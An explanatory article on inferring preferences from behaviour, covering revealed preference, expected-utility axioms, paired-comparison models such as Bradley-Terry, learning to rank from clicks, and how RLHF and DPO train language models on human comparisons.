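# Inferring preferences from behaviour in AI, and the boundary between agent and environment

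## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Preference learning is the attempt to infer what a person, an animal or an AI system values from its choices. The simplest case is a single choice between two options. In an example from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa, a diner who can have chicken or steak tartare orders the chicken, and anyone watching will conclude that he likes chicken better. The diner is the observed agent, and whoever or whatever does the inferring is the learner. Economists have studied such inferences since the 1930s, and AI researchers later took them up for machines that learn from people.

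### Preferences, utilities and rewards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. This differs from the claim that one option is better than another, and from the claim that either is good. A diner may prefer one dish to another and still think poorly of both. Enough comparisons make an ordering of options from better to worse. For example, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Preference*, describes a coffee drinker named Sam who prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea. A utility function assigns numbers to such an ordering. Sam's drinks could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, since only the order matters at this stage.

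A utility function can represent an ordering in this way only if the ordering is complete and transitive. A complete ordering ranks any two options. In a transitive ordering, if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that people's preferences can violate either condition. Someone may be unable to rank losing the pyramids at Giza against losing the giant panda, which makes her preferences incomplete. Transitivity can fail when someone who likes unsweetened coffee compares a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Because nobody can taste a single grain, she may rate each cup level with the next but still prefer the first to the thousandth.

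Most behaviour is a series of small steps, which AI researchers usually model as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the standard definition of an MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a cleaning robot in a flat with two dirty rooms, each state specifies where the robot is and which rooms are still dirty, the actions are to clean and to change rooms, and the transition function might make cleaning succeed nine times in ten. The reward function assigns a number to each step, here 1 when a dirty room becomes clean and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability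 of each action, in every state. The robot's policy could be "clean if this room is dirty, otherwise change rooms".

The score of a whole run is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so earlier rewards count for more. With γ = 0.9, a robot that immediately cleans one room, then crosses to the other and cleans it, scores 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. If it idles for one step first, it scores nine tenths of that. A reward function assigns numbers to steps, whereas a utility function assigns them to outcomes. When the outcome is the entire run, the discounted sum is itself a utility function, though of a special additive kind. Skalse and Abate point to natural preference structures that no reward function can express.

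### Revealed preference

Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, but nobody could measure it, and by the 1930s many wanted to abandon the concept. Paul Samuelson went furthest in 1938, when he set out to base consumer theory on choices alone and free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). Under his approach, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she buys.

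Samuelson's condition on such choices is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who chooses X from a menu that also offers Y must not choose Y from another menu that also offers X. For example, a shopper who can afford either an apple or a banana on Monday buys the apple. On Tuesday the prices have changed, but she can still afford either, and she buys the banana. This violates the axiom, and no ordering that ranks one fruit strictly above the other explains both choices. Indifference between the fruits would explain them, but as Isaac points out, a person indifferent between all bundles could buy any of them. Tests of the theory on real purchases therefore have to assume that, for any bundle, some slightly different one would suit the shopper better.

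A person's choices satisfy the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking rationalises them, meaning that from every menu she chooses exactly the items that no other item on the menu is ranked above. An observer can work out the ranking from her choices on menus of two items. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, calls this theorem linking the axiom to preferences foundational.

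The theorem assumes that the observer sees choices from every possible menu, and it can fail otherwise. Suppose someone picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If the observer only sees menus of two, these choices satisfy the weak axiom, but no ordering fits them. A menu with all three would reveal a violation. For example, if she picks X from it, she has chosen X when Z was available, although she earlier chose Z over X. Shoppers' budgets may never produce such a menu. For that setting, the economist Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom in 1950 that rules out the cycles directly. Isaac credits him with proving that demand satisfies this axiom exactly when well-behaved preferences could have generated that demand.

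Even a perfect record of choices between pairs can fail to predict choices from a larger set. Schenone describes a shopper who, offered fruit in pairs, always takes apples, treats bananas and kiwis as equals, and takes dates last. These choices form a complete and transitive ranking, yet when offered all four fruits together, she is content with either apples or dates. A learner that had observed only the pairs would wrongly predict that she would accept only apples. This matters for comparison models, which estimate scores from choices between a few items at a time.

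In the second half of Luce and Raiffa's example, the diner hears that the kitchen also has frog legs and orders the steak tartare, which violates the weak axiom. The usual explanation is that frog legs on the menu are a sign of a good restaurant, where he is willing to risk raw beef. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Neither of them seems irrational. The frog legs changed what the diner believed about the steak tartare at that restaurant, and for Erna, taking the only fruit left is a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange. A violation of the axiom shows that the inference has gone wrong somewhere, but the fault may lie in the observer's list of options as easily as in the chooser.

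When the axiom holds, there are different views of what the observer has found. On a behaviourist reading of Samuelson, the preference is the pattern of choice, and there is nothing further to infer. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind which, together with beliefs, causes the choice. For example, someone choosing a university course acts on both what she wants and what she thinks the course will lead to, and an observer cannot separate the two from her choice alone. Mentalists may also deny that machines and institutions have preferences, even when their behaviour looks like choice. Functionalists identify preferences by the part they play in producing behaviour, so machines could have them too. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed sequences of actions. In practice, work on IRL mostly assumes that there is something behind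 the behaviour that the inference can get right or wrong. Skalse and Abate, for instance, set up the problem with an unknown reward function from which the policy follows.

### Preferences over lotteries

An ordering of drinks doesn't show how much Sam prefers one to another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to infer this from choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose Sam can have either a black coffee for certain or a ticket that gives him a cappuccino with probability p and a tea otherwise. He takes the ticket when p is near 1 and the coffee when p is near 0, and he is indifferent at some point in between, say p = 0.7. If cappuccino has a utility of 1 and tea has 0, black coffee must have a utility of 0.7, because that is the expected utility of the ticket.

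The method depends on four axioms. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains them in words, and lecture slides from NC State (2022) give formulas for continuity and independence. Below, L, M and N are lotteries, ≻ means strict preference and ⪰ means "at least as good as".

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ⪰ M or M ⪰ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ⪰ M and M ⪰ N, then L ⪰ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N. However bad N is, a small enough chance of it does not spoil L.
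- Independence: L ⪰ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ⪰ αM + (1 − α)N, for every N and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, changes nothing.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that L ⪰ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M. The agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem fixes u only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so au + b, with a greater than 0, represents the same preferences, and no other function does. Sam's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 could as well be 15, 12 and 5. The ratio of the gaps stays the same, since the step from tea to coffee is still seven thirds of the step from coffee to cappuccino. The number 12 means nothing by itself, and neither does its being higher than another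 drinker's 9. The earlier utilities of 100, 2 and 1 gave the right order but are now wrong, because with those numbers Sam would give up a certain coffee for a 2 per cent chance of a cappuccino.

A standard defence of transitivity is that people with intransitive preferences can lose money. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each improvement, can swap A for C, C for B and B for A. She then owns the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that behave like maximisers. This is a reason to expect approximately coherent preferences in some settings, but it doesn't show that a particular person has them.

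According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can use the theorem in either direction, starting with utilities to work out what an agent ought to prefer, or starting with preferences to derive the utilities. A learner always starts with preferences, so the utilities it derives are a representation of the choices. A related theorem by Leonard Savage derives probabilities as well as utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* caution that these derived numbers need not match what the agent believes and desires, although the best explanation of the choices would often seem to be that they do.

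### Copying an agent and serving it

How accurately we need to infer preferences depends on how we will use them. Someone who always climbs the stairs to her fourth-floor office may enjoy the exercise or dread the lift. A robot trained to copy her route will take the stairs under either reward function, so inferring the wrong one does no harm. But an assistant booking her a hotel room needs to know which is right, because she would be happy with a room on the twentieth floor only if she enjoys the climb.

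Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. In imitation learning, which aims to clone behaviour, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's own as long as they help with the cloning. When the aim is to understand what the agent wants, the inferred preferences must be as faithful as possible. They also prove that, if the standard assumptions about how people choose are correct, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learnt it. They cannot guarantee this for new environments, and an assistant is nearly always in a new environment, if only because the assistant is now part of it.

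### The standard picture of agent and environment

Nearly all of this work is based on a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the world is in some state, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. Levine describes the general version, in which the agent cannot see the state directly and its policy selects each action based on its past observations and actions. In a plain MDP the agent sees the state directly. In both versions, only observations going in and actions coming out cross the boundary between agent and environment. For the cleaning robot, this boundary runs through the camera and the motors. The learner usually sits outside the loop and records what happens. Researchers who study embedded agents, which are physical parts of the environment they act on, dispute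 this picture.

A learner that infers preferences this way assumes, among other things, that it knows which thing in the world is the agent and which options the agent had. It might take the agent to be the diner, for example, rather than the diner together with the friend whose advice he follows. Skalse and Abate allow that the learner may not know the transition function or the discount factor, but note that it generally has to know the states and actions, because a policy maps states to actions.

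The learner also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. In the simplest model, the agent always picks the best action. In a common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so worse mistakes are less likely.

The learner also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed while the learner watches and acts. Habits are a familiar exception. If a consumer knows that what she eats today will change what she wants tomorrow, it is rational for her to plan a lifetime's consumption as one choice. An economist who recorded all her purchases would then, according to Isaac, have a single observation.

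## Learning scores from comparisons and rankings

Revealed preference theory treats each choice as exact, but people who face the same two options twice often choose differently, and one reversal is enough to violate the weak axiom. Still, someone who picks one wine over another nine times in ten probably likes it better. Comparison models use this inconsistency by giving each item a score and assuming that the wider the gap between two scores, the more reliably a person picks the higher-scoring item. The learner can then estimate the gap from how often the person picks each item.

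### From noisy judgements to scores

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a model for judgements that have no physical scale, such as which of two handwriting specimens is better. Each time a judge looks at a specimen she forms an impression of its excellence, and the impression varies from one look to the next. Thurstone defined the scale so that the impressions of any one specimen form a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around its score. The judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. This gives

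s(A) − s(B) = x √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores, and σ(A) and σ(B) are the standard deviations of the impressions. The correlation r is positive if, for example, a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens. The number x is the share of comparisons that A wins, converted into standard deviations, so x is 0 for a share of 50 per cent and 0.84 for 80 per cent.

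With a separate correlation for every pair, the unknowns would always outnumber the equations, so Thurstone worked through a series of simplifications. In the simplest, Case V, r is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Then

P(A beats B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Researchers now fit models of this kind to the choices of language models as well.

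The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the best-known alternative in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess in the 1920s. It replaces Φ with the logistic function:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The score gap is now the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If we call v(A) = exp(s(A)) the strength of A, the probability that A beats B is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). An item with three times the strength of another beats it three times in four.

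Bradley-Terry also follows from Thurstone's model if the noise has a different distribution. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, the noise is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus alone determines it, the noise typically follows a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry. The two models usually fit data about equally well, and most people choose Bradley-Terry because it is easier to compute.

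R. Duncan Luce, whose diner appeared earlier, extended the formula to larger menus in 1959. Under his choice rule, the probability of picking an item is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the menu:

P(A from menu M) = v(A) / (sum of v(k) over all k in M)

Since strength is the exponential of the score, this is Boltzmann rationality with scores as values. Luce derived the rule from an axiom about consistency between menus. Under this axiom, removing some items from a menu and rescaling the remaining choice probabilities to add up to 1 gives the choice probabilities for the shorter menu. Hamilton and colleagues show that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when such strengths exist, and that the strengths are then unique up to a common factor. A learner can therefore add the same constant to every score without changing any prediction.

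The Plackett-Luce model, which Robin Plackett completed in 1975, covers whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of Luce choices, in which the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. For three items,

P(A first, B second, C third) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C)) × v(B) / (v(B) + v(C))

If three items have strengths of 12, 3 and 2, someone who ranks them by choosing the best first will order them from strongest to weakest with probability 12/17 × 3/5, or about 0.42. Someone who chooses the worst first, with the same pairwise odds, will produce this order with probability of about 0.44. So even with rankings, the learner has to assume something about how people arrive at their answers.

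### Fitting the scores

A learner that has only comparisons must find the scores that make them most probable. Let c(i,j) be the number of times item i beat item j. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of all the results, leaving out a constant:

ℓ = sum over all pairs of [c(i,j) ln P(i beats j) + c(j,i) ln P(j beats i)]

In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of ℓ with respect to an item's score is the item's actual number of wins minus its expected number under the model. Fitting therefore raises the score of any item that has won more than expected and lowers the score of any that has won less, until actual and expected wins agree for every item. Because ℓ has only one peak, the starting point does not affect the result.

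Suppose A beats B in 80 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 100, and nobody has compared A with C. All scores start at 0, so the model predicts that every item wins half the time. A has won 80 times, 30 more than the predicted 50. B has won 80 of its 200 comparisons, 20 fewer than predicted, and C has won 40 of 100, 10 fewer than predicted. If the learner changes each score by a hundredth of this difference, the scores become 0.30, −0.20 and −0.10. B is now below C, although B won most of their comparisons, because its losses to A lowered its score. Now that A has a higher score than B, the model predicts more of those losses, so they lower B's score less, and B overtakes C on the third step.

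At the peak, the gap between A and B is ln 4, or 1.39, since A won at odds of 80 to 20. The gap between B and C is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The gap between A and C must be their sum, ln 6, which is the same as multiplying the odds, 4 times 1.5, to get 6. The model therefore predicts that A beats C with probability 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Thurstone's Case V gives almost the same prediction from the same data.

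Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analyses a real taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons. Variant 1 won 66 comparisons and variant 3 only 56, but variant 3's fitted strength is about twice variant 1's, because variant 1 took part in more than twice as many comparisons. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4 directly, but their fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that variant 3 would win 62 per cent of the time.

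The method doesn't work if the results are too one-sided. If A had won all 100 of its comparisons with B, widening the gap between their scores would always improve the fit, so no finite scores would be best. Hamilton and colleagues therefore require that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

### When the prediction fails

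Now suppose someone compares A with C 100 times and A wins only 50. The learner can refit the scores to all 300 comparisons, but the new scores fit the data poorly. They predict that A beats B 67 times, when it actually won 80, and that A beats C 63 times, when it won 50. They also rank C above B, because C has 90 wins in total to B's 80, even though B beat C 60 times out of 100.

Bradley gives a test for whether a misfit like this could be due to chance. It compares the fitted model with one that has a separate probability for every pair. With t items and every pair compared, the test has ½(t − 1)(t − 2) degrees of freedom, which is 1 for three items. If the model were right, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. For these results it is about 24, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

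The problem is the assumption that each item has the same score whatever it is compared with, and changing the noise distribution would not help much. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the widest of the three, so any model in which wider gaps mean more reliable choices predicts that A beats C more than 80 per cent of the time.

In Bradley's experience the model usually fits data from food and consumer tests. When it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, which sways judgements of any pair containing that item. For example, A, B and C might be biscuits, with ginger only in C. Tasters might judge A against B on crunch, but choose between C and either of the others mainly by whether they like ginger. The 50 in 100 would then depend on how many tasters like ginger, and very little on A's crunch.

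### Ranking new items

So far the learner can only score items that someone has compared. To rank new items, it needs to compute scores from their properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an early version by A. Springall, in which an item's log-strength is a weighted sum of its measured properties and the learner estimates the weights. For biscuits, the properties might be sugar, fat and thickness, and the weights would give a score for any new recipe. Reward models, which score the outputs of AI systems, use a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

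Machine-learning researchers distinguish several ranking tasks by what the learner receives and what it must produce. In the task that Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's *Preference Learning* calls label ranking, the learner receives descriptions of people or other cases and, for each case, some pairwise preferences between labels from a fixed list. It must produce a rule that ranks the whole list for any new case. For example, a travel company might learn from past customers how age and family size affect preferences between types of holiday apartment, and then rank the types for a new customer.

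In instance ranking, the training data are cases graded on an ordered scale, not comparisons between cases. The learner must produce a rule that sorts new cases so that those deserving higher grades come first. In Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's example, the cases are conference submissions that reviewers have marked reject, weak reject, weak accept or accept. The learner's error is the number of pairs of new submissions in which it ranks a paper with a lower grade above one with a higher grade.

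The input for object ranking is a set of pairwise preferences between objects, which are usually described by their features. The output is a rule that can order any new collection of such objects, as a search engine orders web pages. People seldom look past the first ten results, so researchers often judge a ranking mainly by the top of the list.

### From clicks to constraints

Search engines rarely get explicit comparisons from their users, but they record clicks. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims showed how to turn clicks into preferences. Users choose from the results they have seen, so a click doesn't mean that a page is relevant in an absolute sense. Even the best page on the web would get almost no clicks at rank 10,000. In records of about 1,400 queries to an earlier search engine, the average rank of the clicked links was nearly the same for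 three ranking methods, although people judged the methods to differ substantially in quality.

Joachims describes a user who searched for "support vector machine" and clicked on links 1, 3 and 7. If she read from top to bottom, she saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking on 3, which suggests that she preferred 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, she preferred 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6, which makes five comparisons in total. Her clicks don't show whether she preferred link 1 to any other, since there was no link above it to skip, or whether she preferred 3 to 7, since she clicked on both.

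The ranking SVM (a support vector machine adapted to ranking) learns from such comparisons. It describes each page by features of its match with the query, such as how many words they share, and scores it by a weighted sum of them. For every comparison it sets a constraint that the preferred page should score at least 1 more than the other:

w·f(preferred) ≥ w·f(other) + 1 − ξ

Here w is the list of weights, f gives a page's features, and ξ is a slack of zero or more that allows the constraint to be violated. Training minimises ½w·w + C × (sum of all slacks), where C sets how much reducing the slacks matters relative to keeping the weights small. Suppose the features are shared words and links from other sites, with values of 2 and 5 for link 3, and 3 and 1 for link 2. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 put link 3 ahead by exactly 1, so the slack is 0. With weights of 1 and 0.1, link 3 falls 0.6 behind,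 so the slack must be 1.6.

Finding the weights that violate the fewest comparisons is computationally intractable in general. The version with slacks has no local optima that fall short of the best solution, and it works like an ordinary classifier trained on differences between pages. Joachims reports that a search engine trained this way on the clicks of one group of users outperformed the Google of the time after only a couple of hundred training examples.

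The accuracy of the inferred preferences depends on the assumption about how people read. A user who skips link 2 because she already knows the page generates the same constraint as one who finds it irrelevant. The method also never generates a constraint that favours a higher link over a lower one, so if the features included a link's current position, a rule that reversed the old ranking would satisfy every constraint.

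### Cycles

Comparison models allow for cycles, but only by chance. If A, B and C have strengths of 12, 3 and 2, a person who compares each pair once has about a 7 per cent chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and exactly the same chance of producing the reverse cycle. Hamilton and colleagues list this equality among the conditions that lead to the Bradley-Terry model.

The model cannot represent a systematic cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 of 100 comparisons. Every item then has 100 wins in 200 comparisons. In a balanced design like this one, the fit uses only these totals, so the fitted scores are all equal and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. The learner would conclude that the person is indifferent between the items, although she has a clear preference in each pair.

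One fix is to drop scores and learn, separately for each pair, the probability that the person chooses one item over the other. This fits any cycle, but for 100 items it takes 4,950 numbers, while Bradley-Terry needs 99, and it can't predict choices between pairs that nobody has compared. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe a less demanding approach, in which the learner trains a rule to predict which of two items the person would choose. If the application needs a ranking, the learner can look for the one that contradicts the fewest predictions. But no ranking fits a true cycle, so the learner has to pick one without support from the data.

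### Irrelevant alternatives

Luce's rule implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The diner who switched from chicken to steak tartare when he heard about the frog legs violates it. In a standard counterexample, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, so both have equal strength. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour, which he doesn't care about. If he had to choose between the two buses, he would take each half the time, so the blue bus has the same strength too. Luce's rule now gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. But the blue bus gives him no new reason to leave the car at home, so he would more plausibly still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

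As with the shopper choosing fruit, pairwise comparisons would not reveal the problem, because all three pairs split evenly, as equal scores predict. Luce anticipated something like this when he noted, according to Hamilton and colleagues, that when people make a complex choice in stages, the result is likely to depend on how they group the options.

A nested model includes the grouping explicitly. The commuter first chooses between car and bus, with probability 1/2 each, and then between the colours, so the car has probability 1/2 and each bus has 1/4. Alternatively, the learner can allow the noise of similar options to be correlated, as Thurstone's general formula does for pairs. If the commuter's passing feelings about the red bus always match those about the blue one, the correlation is 1 and the two buses compete with the car as a single option. Either way, the learner needs to know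 which options the commuter sees as similar. It can assume this in advance or estimate it from choices on larger menus, but it can't infer it from pairs like these.

### Comparing people

Learners often pool the answers of many people, which can hide disagreement. In an experiment by Bradley and Terry, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair. The three diets won 1, 7 and 7 comparisons with the first taster, and 7, 5 and 3 with the second. The pooled totals are 8, 12 and 10, which give no evidence that anyone prefers any diet, but a test for disagreement between the tasters is significant. Thurstone had warned that pooling judges is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features.

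The usual fix is to give people or groups their own scores. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that do this. Random effects let each person's scores deviate from the average, and subject predictors relate the scores to characteristics such as age.

Separate scores show who disagrees, but not who cares more. Suppose Ann picks tea over coffee 90 times in 100, and Ben picks coffee over tea 60 times in 100. Ann's score gap is ln 9, or 2.20, and Ben's is 0.41. This doesn't show that tea matters more to Ann than coffee does to Ben, because the model measures each gap in units of that person's own noise. If Ben's judgements are about five and a half times as noisy as Ann's, because he is tired or answers carelessly, their preferences are equally strong. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* makes the same point with an example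 of a single judge, who notices two gaps 71 per cent of the time each, even though one is 50 per cent larger, because the noise is greater for the larger gap. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, later called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective".

More comparisons of the same kind would not put Ann and Ben on one scale. To do that, the learner has to assume something about them, for example that both answer with equal noise, or that the distance from worst option to best is the same for everyone. A learner that adds up their fitted scores is already assuming equal noise. It would serve tea, and in general would give the most weight to whoever answers most consistently.

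## Training AI systems on human comparisons

Developers also use comparison models to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is useful when people can recognise a good output more easily than they can define one. For example, most people can tell which of two summaries is better, but few could write a formula for summary quality.

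Paul Christiano and colleagues established the method in 2017 by having raters compare short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and the company released ChatGPT later that year.

### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on example responses written by people. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the response she picks and y⁻ the one she rejects.

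The reward model is a neural network that gives each response a score r(x, y). For each comparison, its loss is

loss = −ln logistic(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where logistic(z) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of z. If both responses have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen response is one point ahead, and rises to 1.31 if it is one point behind. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, and the network can then score responses that nobody has compared.

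In the last step, the developer trains the language model itself. It is now the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that copy, and its average without the β is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty is there because the raters compared outputs of the starting model, so the reward model's scores are less reliable for outputs of a very different kind. The number β sets the price of drifting.

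The best possible policy under this objective is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective for a single prompt as β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise.

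Suppose the starting model gives a clear answer 20 per cent of the time and a muddled one otherwise, and the reward model scores the clear answer 1 and the muddled one 0. With β = 1, the probability of the clear answer rises to 40 per cent. With β = 0.25, it rises to 93 per cent.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

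r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model only needs the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same term β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β ln(π\*(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β ln(π\*(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

DPO puts this gap into the reward model's loss, replacing π\* with the policy being trained. Training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, both measured against the starting model. In the example with β = 1, the clear answer went from 20 to 40 per cent and the muddled one from 80 to 60. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.70 and −0.30, and their difference is 1, the gap between the scores.

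DPO therefore makes the same assumption about raters as RLHF with a reward model. It also has the same problem with one-sided results, because each pair of responses often appears only once in the data.

### Other training signals

Developers now combine human comparisons with other signals. A language model can make the comparisons more cheaply than people can, and a reward model can learn from this AI feedback in the same way. Its scores then reflect the language model's choices, which match people's preferences only as far as the language model judges as people would. For maths problems with known answers and code with tests, a program can check the output, so no rater is needed. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model (2025) with automatic checks on maths and code, but used reward models for more open-ended requests. Human comparisons remain useful where nobody can write such a check.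 *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) still describes fitting a preference model to comparisons and then optimising a policy as a common pipeline.

### Summed reward or regret

When raters compare clips of behaviour, the learner has to assume what about a clip determines its score. Most researchers assume that it is the sum of the rewards in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If actions have certain outcomes,

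regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward that the agent can still collect from a state. Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1, so V(start) is −5. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the second van now has seven steps to go. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the first.

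To compare the models, the researchers taught people the rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties for driving. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They gave both models the true rewards and fitted only an overall scale. On preferences held back for testing, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, where guessing gives 0.69. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. At these losses, the regret model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward.

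The regret model also needed less data. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the learner that assumed regret inferred rewards that led to near-optimal driving more often than the other learner did. With 180 or more, both learners always inferred such rewards.

Summed reward has another weakness in games that can end early. If the learner adds the same constant to the reward for every step, the totals of two equally long clips change by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them stays the same. But the best policy can change. If the van's reward is −1 per step, it should reach its destination quickly, but adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it best never to arrive. Preferences based on regret don't have this problem. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these preferences identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

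*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then mistakes each action's advantage, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one, for its reward. Advantages depend on the environment as well as on what the rater wants. For example, if a road closes, a turn that used to be a mistake may become the best move, although nobody's preferences have changed.

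The choice between the two models matters less for most language models, because raters usually compare single responses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, expect it to matter more as language models take on longer tasks. They also tested whether people's choices can be made to fit more closely whichever model the learner assumes. In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but the choices of those who saw a number moved significantly towards the matching model. Teaching people to calculate either number had a similar effect. When participants switched to a different game, only the training in summed reward carried over, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out.

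These participants had learnt the rewards in advance, so the researchers knew what the answers should reflect. A developer with ordinary raters doesn't know this, so can't easily tell whether a new interface has made the raters' answers more faithful to their preferences or only more regular. Systems that interact with their raters may also change what those raters prefer.

### Raters who disagree

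A reward model usually gets no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

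Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A. If each of the five raters compares every pair once, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to both B and C. B wins more comparisons than A because every rater prefers B to C. Without C, the model would rank A first.

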